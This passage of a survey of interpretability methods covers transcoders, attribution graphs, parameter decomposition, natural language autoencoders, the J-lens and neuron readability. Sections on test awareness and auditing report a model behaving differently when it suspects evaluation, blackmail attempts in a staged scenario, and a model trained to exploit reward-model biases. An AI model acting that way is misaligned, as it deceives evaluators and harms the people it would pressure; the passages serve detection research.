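| Gemma 2 2B | 80.5% | 84.6% | 1.60% | 0.53% |

This is a clear improvement by the usual scores, but Paulo and colleagues didn't test autoencoders for the residual stream or run circuit experiments. Absorption was about as common in transcoders as in autoencoders. The skip matrix improves the approximation by moving part of the computation out of the latents, and Paulo and colleagues left interpreting that matrix to future work.

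### From crosscoders to attribution graphs

Using one transcoder per MLP doesn't solve the problem of features that several layers write together. A crosscoder addresses this with a single set of latents for several layers. Its encoder adds up readings from all of these layers, and each latent has a separate direction for each layer. In the earlier example, where the MLPs of layers 17 and 18 together write the direction $d$ for "this text is a contract", one latent could have the direction $0.4d$ after layer 17 and $d$ after layer 18. But the latent's strength depends on both layers, so it is hard to treat the latent as a step that happens at one of them.

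Cross-layer transcoders keep the order of the computation. Each latent reads the stream at one layer and can write to the output of that layer's MLP and every later one. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained them at Anthropic for Claude 3.5 Haiku and for a small 18-layer model. They approximate the output of the MLP in layer $l$ by

$$\hat{y}^{(l)} = \sum_{k \le l} W_{dec}^{k \to l} a^{(k)}$$

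where $a^{(k)}$ lists the strengths of the latents that read at layer $k$. If three MLPs in a row strengthen the same direction, a single latent can now do the work of three.

Replacing every MLP in this way gives what the group calls a replacement model. The largest one for the 18-layer model, with 10 million latents, matched the original's top prediction on 50 per cent of test tokens. The researchers left out tokens that the original got wrong or predicted with more than 80 per cent confidence, so the figure would probably be higher on ordinary text. Even so, small errors add up over the layers, and the replacement often gives a different answer from the model it is supposed to explain.

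To study a particular prompt, the group therefore adds back the transcoder's errors on it and freezes the attention patterns and layer normalization divisors at their original values. The outputs now match the original model's exactly, and each latent's input is a sum of contributions from earlier latents, token embeddings and errors. An attribution graph shows these contributions as arrows. The arrow from latent $s$ to latent $t$ has the value $a_s w_{s \to t}$, where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$ and the weight $w_{s \to t}$ includes paths through the frozen attention heads.

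One graph shows how the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Latents for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each activate latents that promote an acronym with the right letter in the right position. These letter latents activate latents for saying "DAG", and both the letter latents and the "DAG" latents raise that token's score. Other latents detect that the text is in the middle of an acronym, or that an acronym has begun with N. The word "National" has little influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where attention heads attend, which the graph can't show.

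About a hundred latents are active on each token, and the diagram for even a short prompt can have millions of arrows. Pruning typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and reduces the explained behaviour by 20 per cent, but hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows may remain. People make the diagram readable by sorting the latents into groups.

Matching outputs don't guarantee that the graph shows the right mechanism. The group tested the mechanism by changing the original model's activations along the latents' directions and comparing the effects with the graph's predictions. The effects usually agreed qualitatively with the predictions, with some deviations.

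When attention is frozen, the graph shows what a head carried from one token to another but not why the head attended there. This would matter a lot for indirect object identification. In Wang and colleagues' circuit, the S-inhibition heads steer the name movers' attention away from "John". A graph with frozen attention could show that the model copied "Mary" to the end of the sentence but omit the step that selected that name.

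The fixed connections that made transcoders attractive have been hard to use on their own. Any two latents whose vectors overlap have a connection, even if they are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues found that this interference often made the full set of connections harder to interpret than graphs for single prompts, though they did use the full set to explain how the model adds small numbers. Per-layer transcoders take less effort to train and remain in use. For example, *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses transcoders with 163,840 latents to trace circuits in Qwen 3 models.

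### Does a task have one circuit?

A graph for one prompt is of limited use if the next prompt needs a different one. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested whether circuits are consistent across examples of a task and specific to that task. Their six tasks included addition, indirect object identification and science questions. For each example, they selected the 10% of units with the highest attribution scores. They defined the task's circuit as the units selected in at least half of the examples.

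Consistency is the average share of an example's units that belong to the task's circuit. Specificity is the difference between the accuracy lost by ablating a task's own circuit and the average accuracy lost by ablating another task's circuit. The table gives the results for Gemma 2 2B, with specificity as a percentage of the model's normal accuracy.

| Units | Consistency | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|
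| Attention heads and whole MLPs | 91–100% | −0.2 |
| MLP neurons | 9.4% | 29.7 |
| Latents | 17.3% | 28.3 |

Circuits of heads and MLPs were almost the same in every example, but ablating another task's circuit did just as much harm as ablating the task's own. Circuits of latents were specific to their task but varied from example to example, much like circuits of neurons. The latent circuits were about a tenth the size, averaging 226 latents against 2,242 neurons. A dictionary four times as wide made little difference to consistency on the three tasks tested.

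Indirect object identification shows where the inconsistency may come from. The task's circuit had 256 latents, and the model still got every example right without them. When Li and Subramani instead ablated the top latents of each example, the right name became at least 100,000 times less likely. They conclude that the shared latents represent the sentence's template, while the latents that select the name differ between examples. The score could therefore be low even if the model applied the same procedure to "Mary" in one sentence and "Alice" in another, because the circuits would contain different latents. Wang and colleagues used attention heads to describe the procedure once for all names, but their description left out what the heads carried.

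The test covered latents in only one model, and the autoencoders left up to 53 per cent of the variance unexplained, depending on the layer. Li and Subramani kept this unexplained part fixed during ablation, so the circuit could not include anything in it.

Their results for heads and MLPs raise a doubt about attribution scores in general. The circuits that two scoring methods found for the same task shared only 23 per cent of their combined components, averaged over five models, while the circuits that one method found for two different tasks shared 56 per cent. A circuit can therefore depend more on the scoring method than on the task.

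### Features of the data or features of the model

Bilal Chughtai and Lucius Bushnaq, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, made a more basic objection in *activation space interpretability may be doomed*. Researchers usually split activations into latents and then look for circuits. Chughtai and Bushnaq argue that the first step needs information about the model's computation. Without it, a method finds features of the activations, which describe patterns in the vectors. These may differ from features of the model, which the model uses in its computation.

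Some patterns in a network's activations come from the data. For example, a network might receive inputs $x$ and $y$ that always lie on a complicated curve, but treat the two as independent. Its activations would still contain the curve, and an autoencoder might devote many latents to it, even though the network doesn't use it. Heap and colleagues found similar label scores for trained and random transformers, which supports the worry that latents may reflect the data and not the network's computation.

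Other patterns are by-products of the computation itself. Chughtai and Bushnaq's example is an MLP that calculates $x^2$, and a version with three neurons shows the problem. Let the neurons compute $\text{ReLU}(x)$, $\text{ReLU}(x-1)$ and $\text{ReLU}(x-2)$, and let the next layer combine them as

$$h_1 + 2h_2 + 2h_3$$

For $x = 3$ the neurons give (3, 2, 1) and the sum is 9. The sum is also exact for 0, 1 and 2. As $x$ grows, the activation moves first along (1, 0, 0), then along (1, 1, 0), then along (1, 1, 1). An autoencoder would probably learn directions like these. But the next layer applies the weights (1, 2, 2) to the activation, so that is the direction that matters, and nothing in the activations identifies it.

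In this small case, anyone could find the direction by looking at the next layer's weights. It would be much harder in an MLP that computes 80,000 such functions with 40,000 neurons, which is possible if few are needed at once. The latents might look interpretable, since each would be active only when its function was in use, but their connections to later layers would be hard to make sense of.

A reader replied that researchers can test afterwards whether a latent affects the output. According to the essay, such tests can show that a direction has an effect, but can't easily distinguish the model's own variable from something close to it. Another reader thought that splitting the right information in the wrong way does little harm, because if a model represents "red" and "square" separately, a latent for "red square" still shows what the model represents. Chughtai and Bushnaq answered that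 the same defence would cover the raw coordinates of the activation, which contain all the information with no error. Their answer is fair if the aim is to find the parts of a computation, but weaker if the aim is only a readable summary.

They grant that the argument isn't decisive, and their examples don't show how common these problems are in language models. They consider transcoders and crosscoders a step in the right direction because these methods use more information about the model, but the standard versions have similar faults. For instance, if an MLP simply rotates the curve of $x$ and $y$, a transcoder can learn latents for pieces of the curve and predict each rotated piece from the original.

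### Splitting the weights

Their alternative is to decompose the weights, which define the computation, instead of the activations. In 2026 Bushnaq, by then at the AI company Goodfire, and seven co-authors applied this idea to a small language model. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^\top$$

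Each piece reads the input along one direction, $v_c$, and writes its output along another, $u_c$. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, so the method allows for superposition. A remainder term makes the sum exact.

Many different sums give the same matrix. For example:

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&3\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&3\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1.5&1.5\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1.5&1.5\end{pmatrix}$$

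If the input is (1, 0), the first split needs only one of its pieces to produce the correct output, (2, 0), while the second needs both. Training favours decompositions that need as few pieces as possible on each input. So the method still depends on data, but it evaluates a piece by whether it is needed to produce the model's output, not by how well it describes an activation.

Deleting all the unneeded pieces at once is too weak a test. Suppose a matrix does one job, $A$, and someone splits it into three copies of $A$, each for a different kind of text, plus a piece equal to $-2A$. The four add up to $A$. On any text, one copy is enough, and deleting the other three pieces together leaves the output unchanged. But deleting only $-2A$ leaves $3A$, which is wrong. The method therefore requires that researchers can delete unneeded pieces in any combination, wholly or partly. If $g_c$ is the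 estimated importance of piece $c$ on an input, between 0 and 1, the output should stay the same for

$$W' = \sum_c m_c u_c v_c^\top, \qquad g_c \le m_c \le 1$$

This rules out the false split into copies, so Bushnaq and colleagues expect their method to avoid the feature splitting seen in sparse autoencoders.

The method has gone through three versions. Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition estimated importance from gradients, and each of its components took as much memory as the whole model. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) introduced the smaller pieces and tested random choices of $m_c$. The 2026 version searches for the choices that damage the output most, because random choices can miss a harmful combination.

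Earlier work had decomposed toy models and a single layer of GPT-2 small, but Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a whole language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They report that the resulting pieces were about as interpretable as transcoder latents and split less. They also traced circuits for closing brackets and choosing between gendered pronouns, and edited the weights by hand to change how the model predicts emotions.

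The method also applies to attention, including the query and key matrices, which attribution graphs do not explain. The pieces of attention often span several heads. In layer 1, for instance, a query piece that is active on some linking verbs, such as "is", works with a key piece to detect "it" followed by such a verb. This would help explain why the model attends to particular tokens, though so far for only a few behaviours.

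Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that calling these pieces the model's mechanisms assumes that it has separate mechanisms. Another reader of the earlier essay pointed out that weights can't show whether a classifier is safe unless someone knows what its categories mean, so even a correct decomposition would need labels based on data. The method is also far behind in scale. The language model it decomposes is about the size of Pythia-70M, on which Marks and colleagues built their circuits in 2024, whereas Ameisen and colleagues had trained cross-layer transcoders on Claude 3.5 Haiku by March 2025.

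## Can the residual stream be read without a dictionary?

Bushnaq and colleagues switched from explaining activations to explaining weights. In 2026, two teams at Anthropic continued to explain the residual stream, but without a learned list of latents. One team's method turns an activation into a few short paragraphs of text. The other team's method produces a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make the model output, either immediately or later.

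### From a vector to text and back

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train a language model to describe each activation in words, so there are no latents to label. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two modified copies of the model under study, a verbaliser and a reconstructor. Training repeats four steps:

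1. The researchers run the original model on a text and record the residual stream for one token at a chosen layer.
2. The verbaliser receives a fixed prompt asking it to describe a vector. The prompt contains a placeholder token, and the recorded activation replaces that token's embedding. The verbaliser then writes a text of up to about 500 tokens.
3. The reconstructor, which keeps only the layers up to the chosen one, reads this text and nothing else. A learned linear map turns its vector for the last token into a guess at the original activation.
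4. Training adjusts both copies to make the guess closer to the original.

If $V$ is the verbaliser, $R$ the reconstructor and $z$ the text, the loss is the average of

$$\|h - R(z)\|^2, \qquad z \sim V(h)$$

over many activations $h$. The reconstructor can learn by ordinary gradient descent. The verbaliser can't, because its output is a string of separate tokens, which don't change by tiny amounts. It learns by reinforcement learning instead. For the open models, it writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the ones with smaller errors more likely.

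This loss doesn't require the text to be readable, and at first it wasn't, because the copied model had never received a mid-layer activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore asked Claude Opus 4.5 to summarise what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a passage, and began by fine-tuning both copies on these summaries. They also penalised the verbaliser for drifting too far during reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning on the summaries alone brought the variance explained to 30 to 40 per cent, and reinforcement learning raised it to 60 to 80 per cent. The researchers admit that the summaries introduce unknown biases.

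An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. In one case, the method's descriptions mentioned Russian even before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt. The researchers guessed that some training examples had prompts translated into English but answers left in the original language, and later found such examples. Unlike a probe, the method didn't require them to think of Russian beforehand.

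Researchers can also edit a description and use the change for steering:

$$\Delta = R(\text{edited text}) - R(\text{original text})$$

Opus 4.6 normally ended a couplet about a carrot with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit, its carrots and the rhyme "habit" in the description to a mouse, cheese and "house", and added a multiple of $\Delta$ to the stream. The intervention worked about half the time. In another test, the user asked for an odd number, but the prompt included a reward for even ones, and Opus gave even numbers. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd numbers more common. This second test is better evidence that the text captures something the model uses, because the edit didn't name the new answer. But the model's behaviour on this prompt was fragile, and the experiment apparently can't be repeated through Anthropic's public interface.

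### Unspoken test awareness

Developers test models in staged situations, and a model that recognises the staging may behave better than it would in real use. Some models write that they suspect a test. To look for suspicion that Opus 4.6 didn't write down, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each response, generated a description for each token, and had a grader model check the descriptions for references to a test. They counted a transcript as showing suspicion if at least one description contained such a reference.

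Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary of the work, reports that by this measure Opus showed test awareness on 26 per cent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. The rate was 16 per cent in a test of whether it would do something destructive while coding, though it never said there that it suspected a test. In real conversations on claude.ai, the rate was under 1 per cent.

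Nobody can compare these rates with the model's true level of suspicion, so the researchers changed conditions that should affect it. Steering towards test awareness raised the rate on all six evaluations they tried, and steering away lowered it. When they rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more like real requests, the rate fell or stayed the same on each, although several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

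This is good evidence that the measure rises and falls with something like suspicion, but its absolute value means little. If the flagged descriptions were spread evenly and independently, flagging about 0.6 per cent of them would flag 26 per cent of transcripts. The grader also counted phrases such as "Consistent with swebench task format", which may show only that the model recognised a familiar style of problem. In a blackmail scenario, the measured rate was lower than the rate at which Opus openly wrote that it suspected a test, so sampling 50 tokens can miss even obvious cases.

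### The auditing game

The auditing game has a known answer. It uses a version of the model that Marks and colleagues trained to exploit supposed biases in reward models. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigates the model and wins if it finds the common cause of the model's odd habits.

Anthropic reports that when the agent had no access to the training data, it won 12 to 15 per cent of the time with an NLA. Without one, it won under 3 per cent of the time, even when it had other interpretability tools. One of those tools was a sparse autoencoder trained, like the NLA, on generic text. It had latents for individual habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of exploiting reward models.

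The NLA helped, but the agent still lost at least 85 per cent of the time and didn't find significantly more of the individual habits. When the agent could search the pretraining data, which included made-up documents about the biases, searching worked well by itself and the NLA added nothing. The choice of layer also mattered, as an NLA trained on a layer two thirds of the way through the model mentioned specific biases but not reward models.

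The verbaliser may also have drawn part of the winning descriptions from its own weights instead of from the activation. It started as a copy of the model under investigation, so those weights already held what that model had learned from the documents. This wouldn't matter to an auditor, but it makes the result weaker evidence about what the activation contains.

### Accurate vectors, false sentences

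NLA descriptions contain many false statements. One for the carrot couplet included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appears nowhere in the prompt. Another, for a passage about Korean historical records, named a chronicle that the passage doesn't mention. The share of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, even as the reconstructions improved.

The loss allows this because it is low for any text from which the reconstructor can recover the vector. Suppose the verbaliser writes "King Jungjong" for every passage about Korea's Joseon dynasty. The reconstructor trains on these texts, so it learns to map the name to the direction for the dynasty. The reconstruction is then accurate even when the passage is about a different king and the text is false. The reconstructor may also learn to ignore a false sentence, in which case removing the sentence wouldn't lower the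 error. Since the error is a single number for the whole text, it doesn't show which sentences made the reconstruction accurate.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the two copies had developed a hidden code. They paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French, and the reconstructions got only slightly worse. This makes a code in the exact wording unlikely. It doesn't rule out the problem above, because a false detail such as "King Jungjong" is still false after translation. They also deleted claims one at a time. Deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction more on average than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to tell whether any single claim was true.

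The team therefore trusts broad themes more than details, and gives more weight to claims that recur at neighbouring tokens, which were more often true. Readers can check claims about the prompt against the prompt itself, but not claims about what the model is thinking, which the team tries to confirm by other methods.

An NLA also describes a single vector and doesn't explain how the model computed it. *Describing the computation performed in a stack of transformer layers* proposes "natural language transcoders", which would describe the difference in the stream between two layers, and therefore what the layers in between did.

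### A lens that measures effects

The logit lens works poorly in early layers, so the tuned lens adds a linear map and a constant for each layer, trained to match the model's final prediction. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, argue that the tuned lens is too good at predicting the final output. For one prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to work out "Mars" before it could answer "red". The tuned lens gave "red" from 38 per cent of the way through the model onwards, while "Mars" ranked lower, if it appeared at all. In the earliest layers, the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came almost entirely from the added constant, which is the same for every input.

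Their own method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, measures how activations affect the output instead of learning to predict it. A Jacobian is a table of how much each coordinate of one vector changes when each coordinate of another changes slightly. For layer $l$, the researchers compute

$$J_l = \text{average of } \frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{l,t}}$$

over positions $t$, the same and later positions $t'$, and 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each. They then read an activation with

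$$\text{softmax}(W_U \, \text{norm}(J_l h_l))$$

where $W_U$ is the unembedding. Replacing $J_l$ with the identity matrix gives the logit lens.

The averaging separates what a direction generally stands for from how the model uses it in one prompt. Suppose a small push along some direction raises the score of "spider" by 1 in nearly every text, and also raises "eight" by 5 in a text about counting legs. If only one text in 1,000 is about counting legs, the average effect on "eight" is 0.005, so the lens links the direction to "spider".

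On the Mars prompt, the J-lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successively later layers. Across six sets of prompts with known intermediate steps, it found those steps more reliably than either of the other lenses, though on two sets it was only modestly better than the logit lens. It was the worst of the three at predicting the next token, as one might expect from a method not trained to do so. In roughly the first third of the model, its output was mostly noise.

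### The J-space

The rows of $W_U J_l$ give one direction for each token in the vocabulary. Strictly speaking, these directions are still a dictionary, but the vocabulary fixes its entries and labels, so they need not be learned. Because there are more tokens than dimensions, combining enough directions could produce any activation. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of vectors that a few of these directions, usually at most 25, can produce with non-negative strengths. The part of an activation in the J-space never accounted for more than 10 per cent of the variance.

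To test whether the model uses this small part, the researchers measured an activation's coordinates along two token directions and swapped them, leaving everything at right angles to both directions unchanged. If the coordinates for "spider" and "ant" were 3 and 0.2, they became 0.2 and 3. This swap changed the model's answer from 8 to 6 on a question about how many legs the animal that spins webs has, although neither animal's name was in the prompt. Across 50 such two-step questions, swaps produced the intended answer 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent of the time in Haiku 4.5.

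That doesn't show that the J-space is special, since directions outside it might work equally well. So the researchers also found a direction for each intermediate concept without the lens, by averaging activations from prompts that implied the concept. They split each direction into a part inside the J-space, which usually held 10 to 15 per cent of the variance, and a remainder outside it.

| Part swapped | Intended answer |
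|---|---|
| Inside the J-space | 61% |
| Remainder | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's J-space coordinates held fixed | 6% |

Some of this advantage is built in, because the lens selects directions for their effect on the output. But the last row suggests that the remainder mostly works by changing the J-space in later layers.

Other tasks bypass the J-space. Researchers gave the model a Spanish passage, asked it to name an author who wrote in the same language, and swapped "Spanish" for "French" as it read the question. The model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. Character counting also depended on the task. When the model only had to break lines at the right width, no numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping number directions had no effect. When it was asked for the number of characters in a line,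 numbers appeared and the swap changed its answer. Anyone relying on the J-lens would have missed the curve for character counts that Gurnee's earlier work had found in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

The term "global workspace" in the title comes from a neuroscience theory that information becomes conscious when many processes in the brain can use it at once. The researchers claim a functional similarity and take no position on whether models have experiences.

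Researchers also used the lens in the kind of test discussed above. In a blackmail scenario, they removed the directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional" from Sonnet 4.5's activations. The share of responses that openly mentioned a test fell from 71 to 3 per cent, and attempts at blackmail rose from none to 13 out of 180. An NLA's output can suggest that a model suspects a test, but this experiment shows that the suspicion affected the model's behaviour.

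### Compared with sparse autoencoders

| | Sparse autoencoder | NLA | J-lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training cost | One small network, many activations | Two language models | No training, 1,000 short texts |
| Units fixed in advance | After training | No | Yes, one per token |
| Noticing an error | Leftover vector, but wrong labels don't affect it | Leftover vector, plus claims about the prompt | No leftover to check, only odd readings or failed swaps |
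| Unnamed concepts | Possible, but someone must interpret them | Only if a phrase can describe them | Mostly missed |

An NLA needs much more compute than a sparse autoencoder or a J-lens. For Gemma 3 27B, the NLA's reinforcement learning alone took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors. An NLA also has to generate hundreds of tokens for each activation, which becomes impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. Reading an activation with a trained sparse autoencoder or a precomputed J-lens takes little more than a matrix multiplication.

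The flexibility of NLAs makes their errors harder to handle. A misleading label on a latent misleads in much the same way each time, so researchers can collect examples and correct it. An NLA writes a new text for every activation, and each may contain a new mistake. The J-lens lists words and can't invent a sentence, but a list such as "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the words are related.

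"Unnamed" can mean a concept that researchers hadn't thought of or one that has no name at all. All three methods can reveal the first kind, as the NLA did with Russian, but the second is harder. The J-lens has directions only for single tokens, so it struggles even with some ordinary words and shows "blackmail" as "black". Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues tried an extension that gives longer words their own directions, but they had to list the words beforehand, and it sometimes went straight to the answer, as the tuned lens does. An NLA can combine words freely, but a model with a hidden trigger for bad behaviour might be unable to describe that trigger. A sparse autoencoder doesn't need words to learn a direction. In Sonnet 4.5, at most about 15 per cent of latents lined up with the J-space, once the researchers excluded those that simply promote the next word. Many of the rest tracked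 things that have no single word, such as the first digit of a page range in a citation.

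## Are neurons a better unit of analysis?

Natural language autoencoders and the J-lens are new ways to read the residual stream. Researchers had turned to the stream and to dictionaries partly because they had given up on neurons. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic (2023) called the neuron the most natural computational unit of a network but not "a natural unit for human understanding". In late 2026, researchers at the AI companies Goodfire and Anthropic argued that it was a mistake to give up on neurons, and that most neurons in modern language models make sense.

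Neurons would have practical advantages as a unit of analysis. Finding them requires no training, and using them introduces no reconstruction error. Researchers studying the same model would also work with the same set of neurons, whereas dictionaries trained from different seeds can have different latents.

### Circuits made of neurons

The strongest evidence that latents give smaller circuits than neurons came from Marks and colleagues' 2024 work on subject-verb agreement. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2025) argued that such comparisons had used the wrong neurons. Earlier researchers had counted each coordinate of an MLP's output vector as a neuron, but that vector, like the residual stream, has no privileged basis.

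Arora and colleagues built circuits from neurons instead of sparse autoencoder latents, and also changed how they estimated each neuron's effect. The resulting circuits were as sparse and as faithful as circuits of latents. About 100 neurons were enough to control the model's behaviour on a subject-verb agreement task. On questions that require identifying a city's state and then that state's capital, small groups of neurons handled single steps, and steering those groups changed the answer.

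This removes one argument for dictionaries, but not in every model. In Li and Subramani's later tests on Gemma 2 2B, circuits of neurons were still about ten times as large as circuits of latents. Even a circuit of only 100 neurons may be hard to understand, since each neuron may be hard to interpret.

Another approach is to train a model whose parts are easier to interpret. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) forced most of a transformer's weights to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. They pruned the model to find the part responsible for a simple task, such as closing a string in Python with the right quotation mark. In that circuit, one neuron detects quotation marks and another distinguishes single from double ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and the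 second neuron's output to copy its type.

Sparse weights also change the residual stream. An ordinary transformer works equally well if the stream is rotated and the weights are adjusted to match. But rotation generally turns a weight matrix with many zeros into one with few. For example, a neuron that reads only the first of two coordinates has weights (1, 0). A 45-degree rotation changes them to (0.71, 0.71), which gives the neuron two connections instead of one. Limiting the number of connections therefore favors models in which single coordinates have a meaning. Gao and colleagues found coordinates that matched natural concepts.

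At a given size, sparser weights made the models easier to interpret but less capable. Making the models larger improved this trade-off, but the group had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Because the group trained these models to be interpretable, its success is little evidence of whether ordinary models are.

### The cat and car neuron again

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published at Goodfire on 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata makes the bolder claim that ordinary networks already have readable neurons. He calls the essay a working hypothesis. Cammarata helped establish the old view he now criticizes, as an author of *Zoom In* and the person who started the OpenAI project that used GPT-4 to describe neurons.

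He begins with 4e:55, the InceptionV1 neuron that responds to cat faces and car fronts. After looking at the images again, he decided that it detects a V shape, which appears in both a cat's pointed face and the front of a car seen at an angle. This explanation can be tested on other images. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, the neuron also responds to pool tables but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* adds that it responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, and that round shapes have the opposite effect.

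These extra cases make the explanation more than a description of two pictures. But a V shape doesn't easily explain why cats' legs also excited the neuron in 2020, or why the images optimised for it contained eyes, whiskers and shiny bonnets. Cammarata seems to have moderated the claim. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, he revised the essay on 30 October to say that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as their common feature.

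The other famous example from InceptionV1 was a car detector whose signal spread over several dog neurons in the next layer. Cammarata and Olah found this circuit in 2019 and thought the network was storing the car signal there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now says no later neuron reads that combination. To his knowledge, nobody has published another circuit of this type.

He also retrained InceptionV1 with architectural changes that help deep layers learn, keeping the size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100 per cent of those in the retrained version were. He trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly readable. Smaller networks had coarser categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, while larger ones had separate neurons for specific cars.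 The superposition hypothesis would instead suggest that a network short of neurons starts to combine unrelated things.

The retrained network is good evidence that an image model can work without neurons that mix unrelated features. It is weaker evidence about language models, because they have to store a vast number of rare facts, and superposition should help most with rare features.

### Why related things might share a neuron

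Cammarata proposes an alternative to superposition that he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron starts to detect things near those it already detects, and then things near those. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron might think the network had combined unrelated things at random.

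A small calculation shows why training might produce neurons that respond to related features. Bricken and colleagues' example had one neuron and four equally common features that never occur together, each predicting a different next token. Suppose instead that two of the features, A and B, predict the same token.

| The neuron is on for | Prediction when on | Prediction when off | Average loss |
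|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Their shared token | C's or D's token, equally likely | $\frac{1}{2}\ln 2 \approx 0.35$ |
| A and C | A's or C's token, equally likely | B's or D's token, equally likely | $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ |

Pairing the related features halves the loss. This effect couldn't appear in the main toy networks in *Toy Models of Superposition*, because their features were independent by design. A network that ran short of space had no broader category to represent instead, so it could only drop features or combine unrelated ones. Real features are related in many ways. The calculation shows that networks have a reason to combine related features first, but not that they never combine unrelated ones.

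The hypothesis is also hard to refute, because people are good at finding connections. For example, an appendix to a later Goodfire paper is about a neuron for Colorado that occasionally responds to tornadoes. Tornadoes strike Colorado, and both words end in "-ado", but the real reason could be either of these or neither. A fair test would have to show that the proposed connection predicts new cases, as the V shape did, and that judges can't find equally good connections for random pairs of concepts.

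### Positive and negative poles

In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7 per cent have two related jobs, and he doesn't yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 per cent.

A pole is the positive or the negative end of a neuron's range. With ReLU, a neuron has only one, because its activation can't fall below zero. But many recent models use a design called SwiGLU, in which each neuron multiplies two numbers:

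$$a = \text{SiLU}(g \cdot x)\,(u \cdot x), \qquad \text{SiLU}(z) = \frac{z}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The dot product of $g$ with the input $x$ gives the "gate" value, and the dot product of $u$ with $x$ gives the "up" value. SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and moves large negative ones close to zero.

| Gate, $g \cdot x$ | Up, $u \cdot x$ | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5.7 |
| 3 | −2 | −5.7 |
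| −3 | 2 | −0.28 |
| −3 | −2 | 0.28 |

When the gate is open, as in the first two rows, the neuron can be strongly positive or strongly negative. The two cases may occur on quite different texts, and they add opposite vectors to the residual stream. It is reasonable to describe these two poles separately, but a neuron with a clear positive role and an unrelated clear negative role then counts as two clear poles. If 10 per cent of poles were unclear and were spread independently across neurons, only 81 per cent of neurons would have two clear poles.

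### From 1.7 per cent to 90

Cammarata presents his new figures alongside the 1.7 per cent from his 2023 project, and many readers saw a jump from almost nothing to almost everything. In *I Can See Everything*, the blogger thezvi is enthusiastic about the essay but warns that the figures don't measure the same thing.

| Model and year | Units | Share | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 2023 | All 307,200 neurons | 1.7% | GPT-4's predicted activations have a correlation above 0.7 with the real ones |
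| GPT-2 XL, 2026 | 500 random neurons | About 70% | One main meaning |
| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | Neuron poles | About 90% | One main job, often with related offshoots |

The two results for GPT-2 XL are the most useful comparison because the model is the same. The difference between them comes from the criterion, not the sample, since a random sample of 500 gives an uncertainty of only about 4 percentage points. The 2023 test required a description to predict the neuron's activation on every token, including weak activations, while the new one concerns the main thing the neuron responds to.

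A hypothetical neuron shows how weak activations can lower a score like those from 2023. It has an activation of 10 on one token in 1,000, always about the *Titanic*, and small random activations with a standard deviation of 0.5 on all other tokens. The strong activations contribute about 0.1 to the variance and the weak ones about 0.25. On random text, a description that perfectly predicts the strong activations but none of the weak ones accounts for 29 per cent of the variance. That is a correlation of 0.53, which is below 0.7 even though the neuron clearly has one main function. The 1.7 per cent figure came from a mix of text that included the passages that activated each neuron most strongly. This neuron would score higher on that mix, so the example overstates how much weak activations lowered the 2023 figure.

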